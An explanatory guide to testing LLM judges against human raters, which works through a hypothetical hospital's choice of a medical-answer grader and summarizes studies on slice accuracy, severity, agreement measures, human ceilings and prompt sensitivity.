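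Fable 5 also has a weak slice that isn't visible in its 60% overall accuracy. In 74 of the pairs, the proposals addressed different research questions, and Fable 5 was right about 69% of these. Its overall accuracy implies that it was right about only 4 or so of the other 18, in which both proposals addressed the same question. Guessing would produce a result that bad less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. A research manager choosing among several proposals for solving one problem would need the judge to be accurate on this kind of pair.

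The researchers found the task hard too, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their scores in pairs, and kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and no web searches, so neither had given a considered opinion. If the hospital's clinicians agreed only 53% of the time on some dimension, the staff would need to fix the rubric before testing any judge on that dimension.

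If most of the Spanish answers are about pregnancy and most of the English ones are about heart disease, a low score on the Spanish answers could be due to the language or the subject. To tell which, the staff could translate some of the English answers into Spanish and have the judge grade both versions, since an accurate translation should get the same safety grade. They would still need some answers originally written in Spanish, because those are what the judge will see in use.

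### Who or what wrote the answers

A judge that grades people's work well may do worse on work by models. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 solutions to German law exam problems. People wrote 15 unaided and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who had written it, and GPT-5.4-mini graded it on the same ten dimensions.

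| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the reviewers | Written by people (30) | Written by models (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on correctness of the result | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Correlation on the total score | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement test | passed | failed |

The replacement test checks whether a judge agrees with the other reviewers about as well as the reviewer it would replace does. GPT-5.4-mini failed this test on the models' solutions, and noisier human grades don't explain the failure. The reviewers agreed with one another almost as well on those solutions as on the ones people wrote unaided, and better than on the ones people wrote with AI.

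However, these samples are small. A correlation of 0.62 from 15 solutions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.86, so the drop from 0.76 could easily be chance. The replacement test is also harder to pass with fewer solutions, because the judge has to reach statistical significance against each reviewer, and each reviewer had graded an average of 18 solutions by people but only 9 by models. But the judge also did worse on a related measure that doesn't depend on significance. It came at least as close to the other reviewers as the reviewer it replaced did 62% of the time on work by people, and 41% of the time on work by models.

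The clearest difference was in how generous some judges were. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored people's solutions 6.8 points out of 100 above the reviewers' average, and models' solutions 18.2 points above it. The difference of 11 points is more than three times its standard error. Using Gemini to compare students with AI systems would have given the AI systems an 11-point advantage. GPT-5.4-mini was within half a point of the reviewers' average for both kinds of solution.

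Judges may also favor their own answers or those of related models. One way to check is to compare how far each judge scores a system above or below the average it gives all systems. Nagl and colleagues published scores from six judges for the same 12 systems. GPT-5.4-mini scored its own answers 3.4 points above its average, while the other five judges scored them 1.2 to 7.7 points below theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a smaller related model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 17 points above its average, compared with 8 to 10 points for the other judges. But GPT-5.4-mini scored the larger GPT-5.4 lower, relative to its average, than any other judge did.

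With only about 15 answers per system, these are hints at most. Nagl and colleagues think any such preference is limited, partly because the other judges' rankings of the systems correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. This is weak evidence against a small preference, since the systems' scores spread over more than 30 points and raising one system's score by 5 would barely change the ranking. The hospital can avoid the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than its assistant, or it can test the assistant's own answers as a separate slice and compare the judge's grades for them with the clinicians'.

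In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four judges that classify answers as harmful or harmless, accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. The answers came from adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' accuracy varied by model and by category of harm, and it was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one type of test, the same judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's.

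People labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so those figures don't describe the judges' accuracy in ordinary use. This left out most refusals and other plainly harmless answers, which are usually easy to classify. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plainly harmless and 100 get flagged. A judge that is right about all of the 900 but only 55 of the 100 is 95.5% accurate overall and 55% accurate on the flagged answers. Researchers who use flagged answers to measure how often a model misbehaves need the lower figure. The audit can't show how often judges miss harmful answers that the judge that did the flagging also missed, because nobody labeled those.

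For some kinds of request, the four judges were nearly unanimous but wrong. So the hospital can't find every weak slice by looking for answers its candidates disagree on. It also needs human labels for some answers they all agree on.

### Whether the dimensions are really separate

A judge's scores on different dimensions may all reflect the same general impression. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges grade answers to 500 difficult questions for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Scores on most pairs of these criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93.

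A judge can pass on every dimension without assessing each one separately. Suppose it judges clarity perfectly and reports its clarity score as its safety score. Its correlation with clinicians on safety will equal the correlation between clarity and safety in the test answers. If clear answers also tend to be safe, that correlation could be 0.8, and the judge will appear to judge safety well. If the two qualities are unrelated, it will be zero. The test therefore needs answers that are good on one dimension and bad on another, such as a clear and friendly reply that recommends a dangerous dose.

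High correlations do not prove that a judge confuses the criteria, because a better model's answers are often both more correct and more complete. The hospital can calculate the same correlations from its clinicians' ratings. If accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.4 in the clinicians' ratings and 0.95 in the judge's, the judge is probably not assessing them separately.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found more separation between judges' verdicts on individual attributes and their overall preferences. In the study, 21 judges compared pairs of answers on 87 attributes, with a separate prompt for each, and also chose the better answer overall. If a judge's attribute verdicts just repeated its overall preference, two judges that preferred different answers would usually disagree on the attributes too. But when two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9%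 of the attributes. This figure excludes two judges strongly influenced by the order of the answers, as well as verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. With all 21 judges, it was 83.6%.

That average also hides large differences. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Correctness and factual accuracy were among the attributes that most influenced judges' overall choices. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so the 91.5% agreement on harmfulness doesn't remove the need to test it against human labels.

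Cao and colleagues may have found more separation partly because they asked about each attribute separately. But when Feuer and colleagues tried separate prompts, the scores changed considerably while the ranking of the graded models stayed the same.

If the hospital plans to use a judge's overall verdict, it should test that verdict as well as the dimensions. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each judge's overall verdicts from its scores on the five criteria. The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning switched off. Testing a judge like that on each criterion would reveal little about its overall verdicts. Judges can also weigh the same facts differently. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges gave matching verdicts on at least 20 attributes and conflicting verdicts on none,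 they still preferred different answers 14.5% of the time.

### Dimensions that people find easy

Staff may be inclined to leave out a dimension because the clinicians find it easy to grade. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, give a reason not to. They compared ratings of 1,600 SummEval summaries by eight people and 17 small open-weight judges. For each group, they fitted a statistical model of how likely a rater is to give a score of c + 1 instead of c:

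log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is how hard it is to get a high score on the dimension, and τ is how hard it is to move up from a score of c to c + 1. The model predicts a rating for each rater, summary and dimension. Cong and colleagues then calculated the average distance between a group's actual ratings and the predictions. A rater's strictness doesn't increase this distance, because the model already accounts for it. They counted a summary as hard to judge on a dimension if the distance was above the group's median.

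| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article's facts | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Consistency was much harder for the judges than for people, while coherence was harder for people. The gap on consistency grew slightly, to 26 points, when Cong and colleagues used only the expert raters and the judges with at least 7 billion parameters. Those two groups broadly agreed on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.69) but hardly agreed on which cases were hard to judge (correlation 0.09).

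"Hard" here means that a group's ratings were erratic, not necessarily wrong. If all 17 judges misjudged coherence in the same way, the cases would look easy. The largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models. Still, checking a summary against its source resembles the hospital judge's task of comparing an answer with a patient's record, so the staff should test that task even if clinicians find it straightforward.

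### How finely to divide the material

Finer slices reveal more failures. Pan and colleagues grouped their 13 types of criteria into four broad types. GPT-4o's lowest score on the broad types was 67.0%, for form, which covers ordering, quantity limits and formatting. Its lowest score on the 13 narrow types was 61.3%, for ordering.

Some of that drop is automatic because the score for a broad type is an average of its parts, so at least one part must score no higher than the whole. Scores on small slices also vary more by chance. The judges' percentages for ordering are consistent with a slice of 75 items. If the slice is that size, GPT-4o's 61.3% has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

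Suppose a judge matches the hospital's clinicians 90% of the time on every kind of answer. If the staff divide their 300 answers into three slices of 100, the judge will almost never score 75% or lower on any of them. If they divide the answers into 15 slices of 20, there is a 48% chance that it will score 75% or lower on at least one. With 15 slices and a pass mark just above 75%, the staff would therefore reject this judge about half the time, even though it has no weakness.

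Nagl and colleagues considered running the replacement test separately for civil, public and criminal law, but each reviewer would have had only three to seven graded solutions in each area, so they combined the three. The combined test gave a usable result, but it can't show whether the judge was weaker in one area of law.

Slicing by one feature at a time uses labels more efficiently than slicing by combinations. If the hospital's answers are evenly spread over three languages, five subjects and four source models, they form 12 overlapping slices of 60 to 100 answers each. Dividing them by every combination of language, subject and model makes 60 slices of five. But single-feature slices can miss a failure that occurs only in a combination. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, one type of test was among the hardest to judge for one model's answers but considerably easier for another's.

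The staff can choose a few combinations in advance, such as drug doses in Spanish, and collect extra answers for those, because the 15 dose answers in their original 300 are too few to divide by language. They can also search the remaining data for other weak spots, but they should check any low score against newly labeled answers before rejecting a candidate over it.

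## Choosing a measure and a pass mark for each dimension

Once the hospital has reference labels for each dimension, the staff can score every candidate on each dimension and find the candidate's lowest score. A low score doesn't always mean poor judgment, because common measures of agreement also depend on how rare failures are and how well people agree with each other, and both differ between dimensions.

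### When failures are rare

Suppose clinicians mark 10 of 1,000 answers as unsafe. A judge also marks 10 as unsafe, but a different 10.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: unsafe | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Clinician: safe | 10 | 980 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 98%. Chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01. Chance explains all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa here, whereas it explained little of the gap on MT-Bench. The near-zero kappa is a fair summary, since the judge found none of the unsafe answers.

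Suppose a second judge catches 9 of the 10 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 50 of the 990 safe ones. Its kappa is only 0.25, the same as Candidate A's on safety in the hospital's first comparison. If half the answers had been unsafe and the judge's error rates had been the same, its kappa would have been 0.85.

| | First judge, 1% unsafe | Second judge, 1% unsafe | Second judge, 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
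| Raw agreement | 98.0% | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| Kappa | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 49.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| False-accept rate | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| False-reject rate | 1% | 5% | 5% |

The false-accept rate is the share of bad answers that the judge passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of good answers that it fails. If unsafe answers are rare and unclear ones are common, a judge with the same two error rates on safety and clarity will have a much lower kappa on safety. Staff who compare kappas will call safety the judge's worst dimension, even though its error rates are no higher there than on clarity.

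Balanced accuracy avoids this problem but, unlike the kappa of 0.25, doesn't reflect the share of flagged answers that are safe. The second judge flags 59 answers, and only 9 of them are unsafe, so a clinician who reviews every flagged answer will spend most of that time on safe ones. Balanced accuracy also gives the two error rates equal weight, which makes little sense if missing an unsafe answer endangers a patient and flagging a safe one takes two minutes of a clinician's time. The staff should look at the two rates separately and set a limit for each.

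Ten unsafe answers are too few to test a judge. A judge that catches 9 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Adding more unsafe answers to the test changes kappa and raw agreement, but the miss rate and false-alarm rate still apply to ordinary use if the added answers resemble the ones the judge will see there.

If every answer in the test gets the same grade on a dimension, kappa and alpha are undefined for that dimension. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system is ready to release, recommends revising the dimension instead of recording perfect agreement.

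### Which way the errors go

A high correlation can hide errors that nearly all go in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-element checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers to include some elements and omit others, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, and only 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong.

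But the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. These rates imply that 84 of its 85 errors were false accepts. If an answer had needed six of the ten elements to pass, the judge would have been wrong on 10% of the answers, nearly always by passing one that should have failed.

Five of the 130 checklist lines also accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Each line applied to about 14 answers, so the judge was wrong roughly 36% of the time on those lines and 3.5% on the rest. If the errors were spread at random, even one line with five errors would be rare. A low score on a dimension may therefore come from a few badly worded lines, which the staff could rewrite before rejecting the judge. Zhu tested only one judge on 13 questions, so other judges may err in the opposite direction. The calculation is easy to repeat for any judge if reference labels are available.

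Measures that don't need reference labels can't replace this check. Zhu also calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a pass mark of 0.7 would have rejected even a perfect judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

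### Harsh and lenient judges

For judges that give scores, the equivalent of a one-sided error is severity, the tendency to score too low or too high. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on its scale of 0 to 1,000. All 12 had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. These are five of them:

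| Judge | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.38 | +30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | 0.38 | −40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −147 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | 0.18 | −148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.25 | −189 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, but Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average. Unlike correlation, weighted kappa responds to severity, but not reliably enough to measure it. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar weighted kappas even though their average scores were 177 points apart.

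The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays but don't document how their raters worked, so lenient raters may explain part of the −189. But all the judges scored the same essays, so the human raters' leniency can't explain the 219-point spread between the most lenient and the harshest judge. On a set of English essays with two trained raters each, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

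Severity matters most when a score decides whether something passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate how harsh Nova Lite was and added that amount to its scores on other essays. Wrongly failed essays fell to 10% of the total, but 16% now wrongly passed.

Correcting the judges' severity fixed only part of the problem, but it took few labels. Averaged over the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 162 with 30 human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. Before rejecting a candidate for a low score on some dimension, the hospital should correct its severity and retest the candidate on different answers.

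Adding a constant won't be enough if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. These gaps exaggerate the pattern, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the raters happened to overrate. Each English essay had two raters, which allowed Sunkavalli to remove that effect. After this correction, the pattern remained in two of four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The hospital should therefore check the judge's severity near the score that decides whether an answer goes out.

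### Comparing a judge with the human ceiling

Even with a suitable measure, the same pass mark may be too strict for one dimension and too lenient for another. Here are Candidate B's kappas from the first comparison, next to invented figures for how well clinicians agree with one another:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate B with clinicians | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
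| Clinicians with one another | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Candidate B as a share of the ceiling | 80% | 95% | 107% | 95% |

Candidate B has its lowest kappa on safety, but its kappa falls furthest below a clinician's on accuracy. A pass mark of 0.65 for every dimension would pass B on accuracy and fail it on clarity, even though B agrees with clinicians on clarity more than they agree with one another.

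The human ceiling on agreement in medicine can be quite low. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. When two physicians checked the same answers against 911 criteria, they agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51, so they would have failed a pass mark of 0.6 for kappa.

OpenAI measured its own grader with macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met," F1 is

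F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times the grader gave that verdict correctly, FP the number of times it gave the verdict wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given the verdict but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same measure, notes that macro-F1 is less sensitive than raw agreement to unbalanced labels. But the balance still affects it. For the judge that caught 9 of 10 unsafe answers, macro-F1 is 0.62 when 1% of answers are unsafe and 0.92 when half are.

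*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which reused OpenAI's grader, reports that the original check covered 34 criteria and 60,896 physician verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. That score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with, which *JHealthBench-L* gives for 52 of the cases. On those, the graders it tested scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. The graders reached about 92% of the physicians' score. But random guesses in the right proportions would score 0.5, so the graders covered only about three-quarters of the distance from guessing to the physicians. A pass mark of "90% of the human ceiling" would pass them on the first calculation and fail them on the second, so the staff need to specify which calculation they mean. They also need a score for each criterion they depend on, because 0.709 combines all 34.

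*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the gap can vary between dimensions. Three people and five judges rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

| Dimension | People with people | Judges with people | Share of ceiling | Judges with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.349 |
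| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.356 |

All the figures are average correlations between pairs of raters. The judges came close to the ceiling on task quality, which measured whether an answer met requirements that raters could verify. On the other two dimensions, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but much less with people.

The comparison is fair only if the judge and the person are measured against the same target. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three people instead of with each person, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human figure of 0.474, even though the judges hadn't improved. Averaging cancels out some of the individual raters' errors, which makes the average easier to match than any one person. A fair method is to leave out one person and compare both that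 person and the judge with the average of the other two.

### Turning the ceiling into a pass mark

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues used two steps. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 of 54 judges reached. They then calculated

z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

The judge's kappa is its average agreement with the three experts, and the human kappas measure the agreement between each pair of experts. Twenty-three judges had a z-score between −1 and 1, which Han and colleagues called human-like, and four scored above 1. These 27 formed the top tier.

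The bar appears to have been lower than the experts' average kappa of 0.80, because Llama 3.3 70B had a positive published z-score with a kappa of only 0.786. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes with the judge being tested.

A bigger problem is that the pass mark depends on how much three human kappas differ, and the more they differ, the easier it is for a judge to pass. If they are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with 0.78 has a z-score of −2.4 and fails. If they are 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, the average is the same, but a judge with 0.65 has a z-score of −0.9 and passes.

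Han and colleagues leave open whether the four judges that scored above the human range were more reliable than people or had ignored subtleties that people disagree about. A score above that range isn't suspicious in itself, because a judge can reach it by being more accurate than people. If clinicians are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make independent errors, two of them will agree 82% of the time, while a judge that is always right will agree with each of them 90% of the time. So for most purposes, a pass mark needs only a lower limit.

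*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a grader if its macro-F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. A poor grader is more likely to meet the second condition on a small test, because fewer labels make the interval wider and so more likely to include the average.

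Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the burden of proof on the judge instead. Like the replacement test in the German law study, theirs compares the judge with each person it would replace. With three clinicians who have all graded the same 100 answers, it works like this:

1. Leave out one clinician.
2. For each answer, check whether the judge or the omitted clinician agrees better with the other two.
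3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the clinician, and how often the clinician does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the clinician's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for the other clinicians and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them, which here means two of three.

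Suppose the judge does better on 15 answers, the omitted clinician does better on 20 and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 80% and the clinician's is 85%. With an ε of 0.2, the judge has to beat 65%. Its share is 15 points higher, or about 2.5 standard errors, so it succeeds. With an ε of 0.1, it has to beat 75%, and its lead of 5 points is less than one standard error, so it fails.

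The choice of ε can decide whether a judge passes. Calderon and colleagues found that almost every judge failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and almost every judge passed when it was above 0.3. They suggest 0.2 for comparisons with experts, 0.15 for other trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, partly because replacing an expert saves more money. For safety, this makes the test most lenient where mistakes do the most harm. They accept other values if researchers justify them, so the hospital could use 0.2 for clarity and 0.05 for safety, as long as it chooses these values before seeing the results.

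Results also varied by dimension. On SummEval's summaries, most judges passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. On images of skin lesions, every judge tested passed on color features but did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion's border was irregular. Yet on the combined features, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against all six human raters. The models are from 2024, so newer ones may do better on shape, but a combined test could still hide a weak dimension.

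Rare labels can distort this test too, but in the judge's favor. People gave 89% of the SummEval summaries a 5 for consistency. Most judges gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly 5s passed, although its correlation with human scores across the whole dataset was only 0.12. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would probably have passed as well. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when the labels are this unbalanced.

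The test also requires the same people to grade every answer, which busy clinicians may not manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of answers with three human labels each, replaces one label per answer with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if disagreement, 1 − α, rises by no more than 10%, with a margin for sampling error. If the clinicians' alpha is 0.60, the mixed group's must be at least 0.56.

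This standard gets weaker as human agreement falls. The judge is in two of the three pairs in each mixed group, so for the group to reach an alpha of 0.56, the judge must agree with clinicians at roughly 0.54, or 90% of their agreement with one another. If the clinicians' alpha is only 0.20, the mixed group must reach 0.12, which requires the judge to agree with them at only about 0.08, or 40% of their own level. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that even a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The hospital should probably require higher human agreement than that for safety, because matching clinicians who rarely agree with one another would not protect anyone.

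The test worked as intended on one dataset of images with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Few datasets allow this check, because most have no correct answers apart from people's labels.

### When experts disagree about the right label

All of these pass marks use people's labels as the standard, but some answers have more than one defensible label. Suppose the assistant recommends ibuprofen to a patient who hasn't mentioned any other conditions. The advice is fine for most adults but risky for someone with kidney disease. A clinician who has to choose one label might find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable.

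If 20 of 100 answers are like this and the clinicians call them all safe, a judge that also calls them safe will score 20 points higher in raw agreement than an otherwise identical judge that calls them unsafe. But the second judge is the better choice if the hospital wants to hold back any answer that could reasonably count as unsafe.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied this problem with eight models and 11 rating tasks. They argue that raters should select every label they consider reasonable and that the people using the judge should decide how to treat ambiguous cases. On a task about toxic comments, the usual agreement measure ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, but Sonnet's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

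Those results depend on an assumption about how often a rater who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The datasets contained only one label per rater, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate that share. Until it reached about 20% to 30%, the best conventional measure chose judges nearly as good as those chosen by their own method. That measure compares the full distribution of human labels with the judge's, not just the most common label. The objection is therefore most serious for dimensions with many ambiguous answers.

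A related problem arises when each expert is sure of the answer but they disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. On the ten answers to two of the questions, the examiners had an alpha of 0.75, and so did a panel of three leading LLM judges. On the five answers to the other question, the examiners' alpha was −0.34. The grading rules didn't specify how to treat a correct conclusion that left out a decisive legal provision. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

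None of the 26 judges reproduced the strict examiner's grades. Twenty-two scored the disputed answers at or near the majority's level, three fell in between, and GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners would reinforce this tilt toward the majority. If the examiners give 7, 7 and 1.5, a judge that gives 7 is off by 5.5 points in total, while a judge that gives 1.5 is off by 11. The second judge would rank lower even if the strict examiner had interpreted the law better. One examiner and three disputed answers are thin evidence for a general pattern, but the arithmetic applies wherever a minority of experts disagrees with the rest.

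The simplest reply is to settle the question in the rubric. A sentence about missing provisions would have given the Thai examiners and the judges a rule to follow, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend instructions that specify how to handle ambiguous cases. The hospital could tell raters to mark an answer unsafe if it would endanger a patient with a common condition that the question doesn't rule out. Some experts may still disagree with the rule, but the people responsible for the assistant will have chosen it openly instead of leaving the choice to whichever judge agrees best with the majority.

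Where no rule can cover every case, raters can select all the labels they find reasonable. Existing labels can still be used. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of label for 100 items let them adjust the rest almost as well as having both kinds for every item. For safety, the hospital could also count an answer as unsafe if any clinician flags it. One clinician may have noticed a drug interaction that the other two missed, and a majority vote would count that clinician's correct label as an error.

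If different groups of people interpret a dimension differently, the staff can test the judge against each group. Omar and colleagues did this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed against all the raters combined, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed against each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed against Latinx raters. Human agreement on this dataset was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test, so even the passes are weak evidence of good judgment.

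Low agreement can mean that the rubric is unclear or that the experts hold different views. Komarla and Szymanski point out that an unclear rubric should be improved, while for differing views the spread of opinion should be reported. To find out which it is, the clinicians can discuss the disputed answers, revise the instructions and grade a new sample independently. If they still disagree, the staff can test the judge on the cases where the rubric gives a clear answer and leave the others to people.

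## Testing whether verdicts survive a change of wording or order

A judge's score on a dimension usually comes from one run with one prompt. If the hospital's staff had written "How safe is this reply?" instead of "Rate the safety of this reply," some grades might have been different, and so might the candidate's lowest score. They can test for this without any new human labels, because the test compares the judge's verdicts with one another:

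1. Have the judge grade every answer twice with exactly the same prompt, with caching off so that the system doesn't just return the stored verdict. The share of verdicts that match is the repeat agreement. The rest is repeat noise.
2. Have it grade every answer with a reworded prompt, also twice. Before looking at any results, clinicians should confirm that both prompts ask for the same thing.
3. If the judge compares pairs of answers, show it every pair in both orders.
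4. For each dimension, subtract the repeat agreement from the agreement after each change. This gives the loss due to wording or order, which is usually negative.

### Repeat noise

How much a judge's verdicts vary when the same prompt is repeated depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) ran judges five times on identical prompts and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. Agreement was 0.89 at a temperature close to zero and 0.39 at 0.7. Even at zero, small differences in how the hardware does its calculations can change a verdict.

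The noise is also concentrated in certain questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for 8 of the 29 questions, each judge went against its own majority more than 20% of the time. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and randomized their order, so these figures include order effects and probably overstate the noise on ordinary pairs.

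Repeating a prompt can reduce this noise. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average. But repetition doesn't remove the influence of the prompt's wording. Yagubyan found that a second prompt with the same meaning changed the 20-run majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests, although this could also happen by chance on closely divided questions.

### Subtracting the noise

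*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the two effects for 25 judges. Its 880 items cover four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each task has five prompts, and each judge evaluated each item with two of them. The prompts differ slightly, for example by asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct."

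The score is

ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is a judge's agreement with itself across two nearly identical wordings of a prompt, minus its agreement with itself when the same prompt is repeated. Llama 3.1 8B gave every summary the same coherence rating when the prompt was repeated, so its repeat agreement was 1.000. Its ratings matched across the two wordings for 66.8% of the 250 summaries, so its JSS was 0.668 − 1.000 = −0.332, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.392 to −0.272. The rating changed with the wording for about 83 summaries.

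The average loss was much larger for coherence than for the other tasks:

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges included | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factuality | 2 | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference | 2 | 20 | −0.045 |
| Relevance | 2 | 24 | −0.034 |

Seven of the 25 judges came from one company, and judges from the same developer may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss of more than 0.02, the smallest loss they considered important, only for coherence and factuality.

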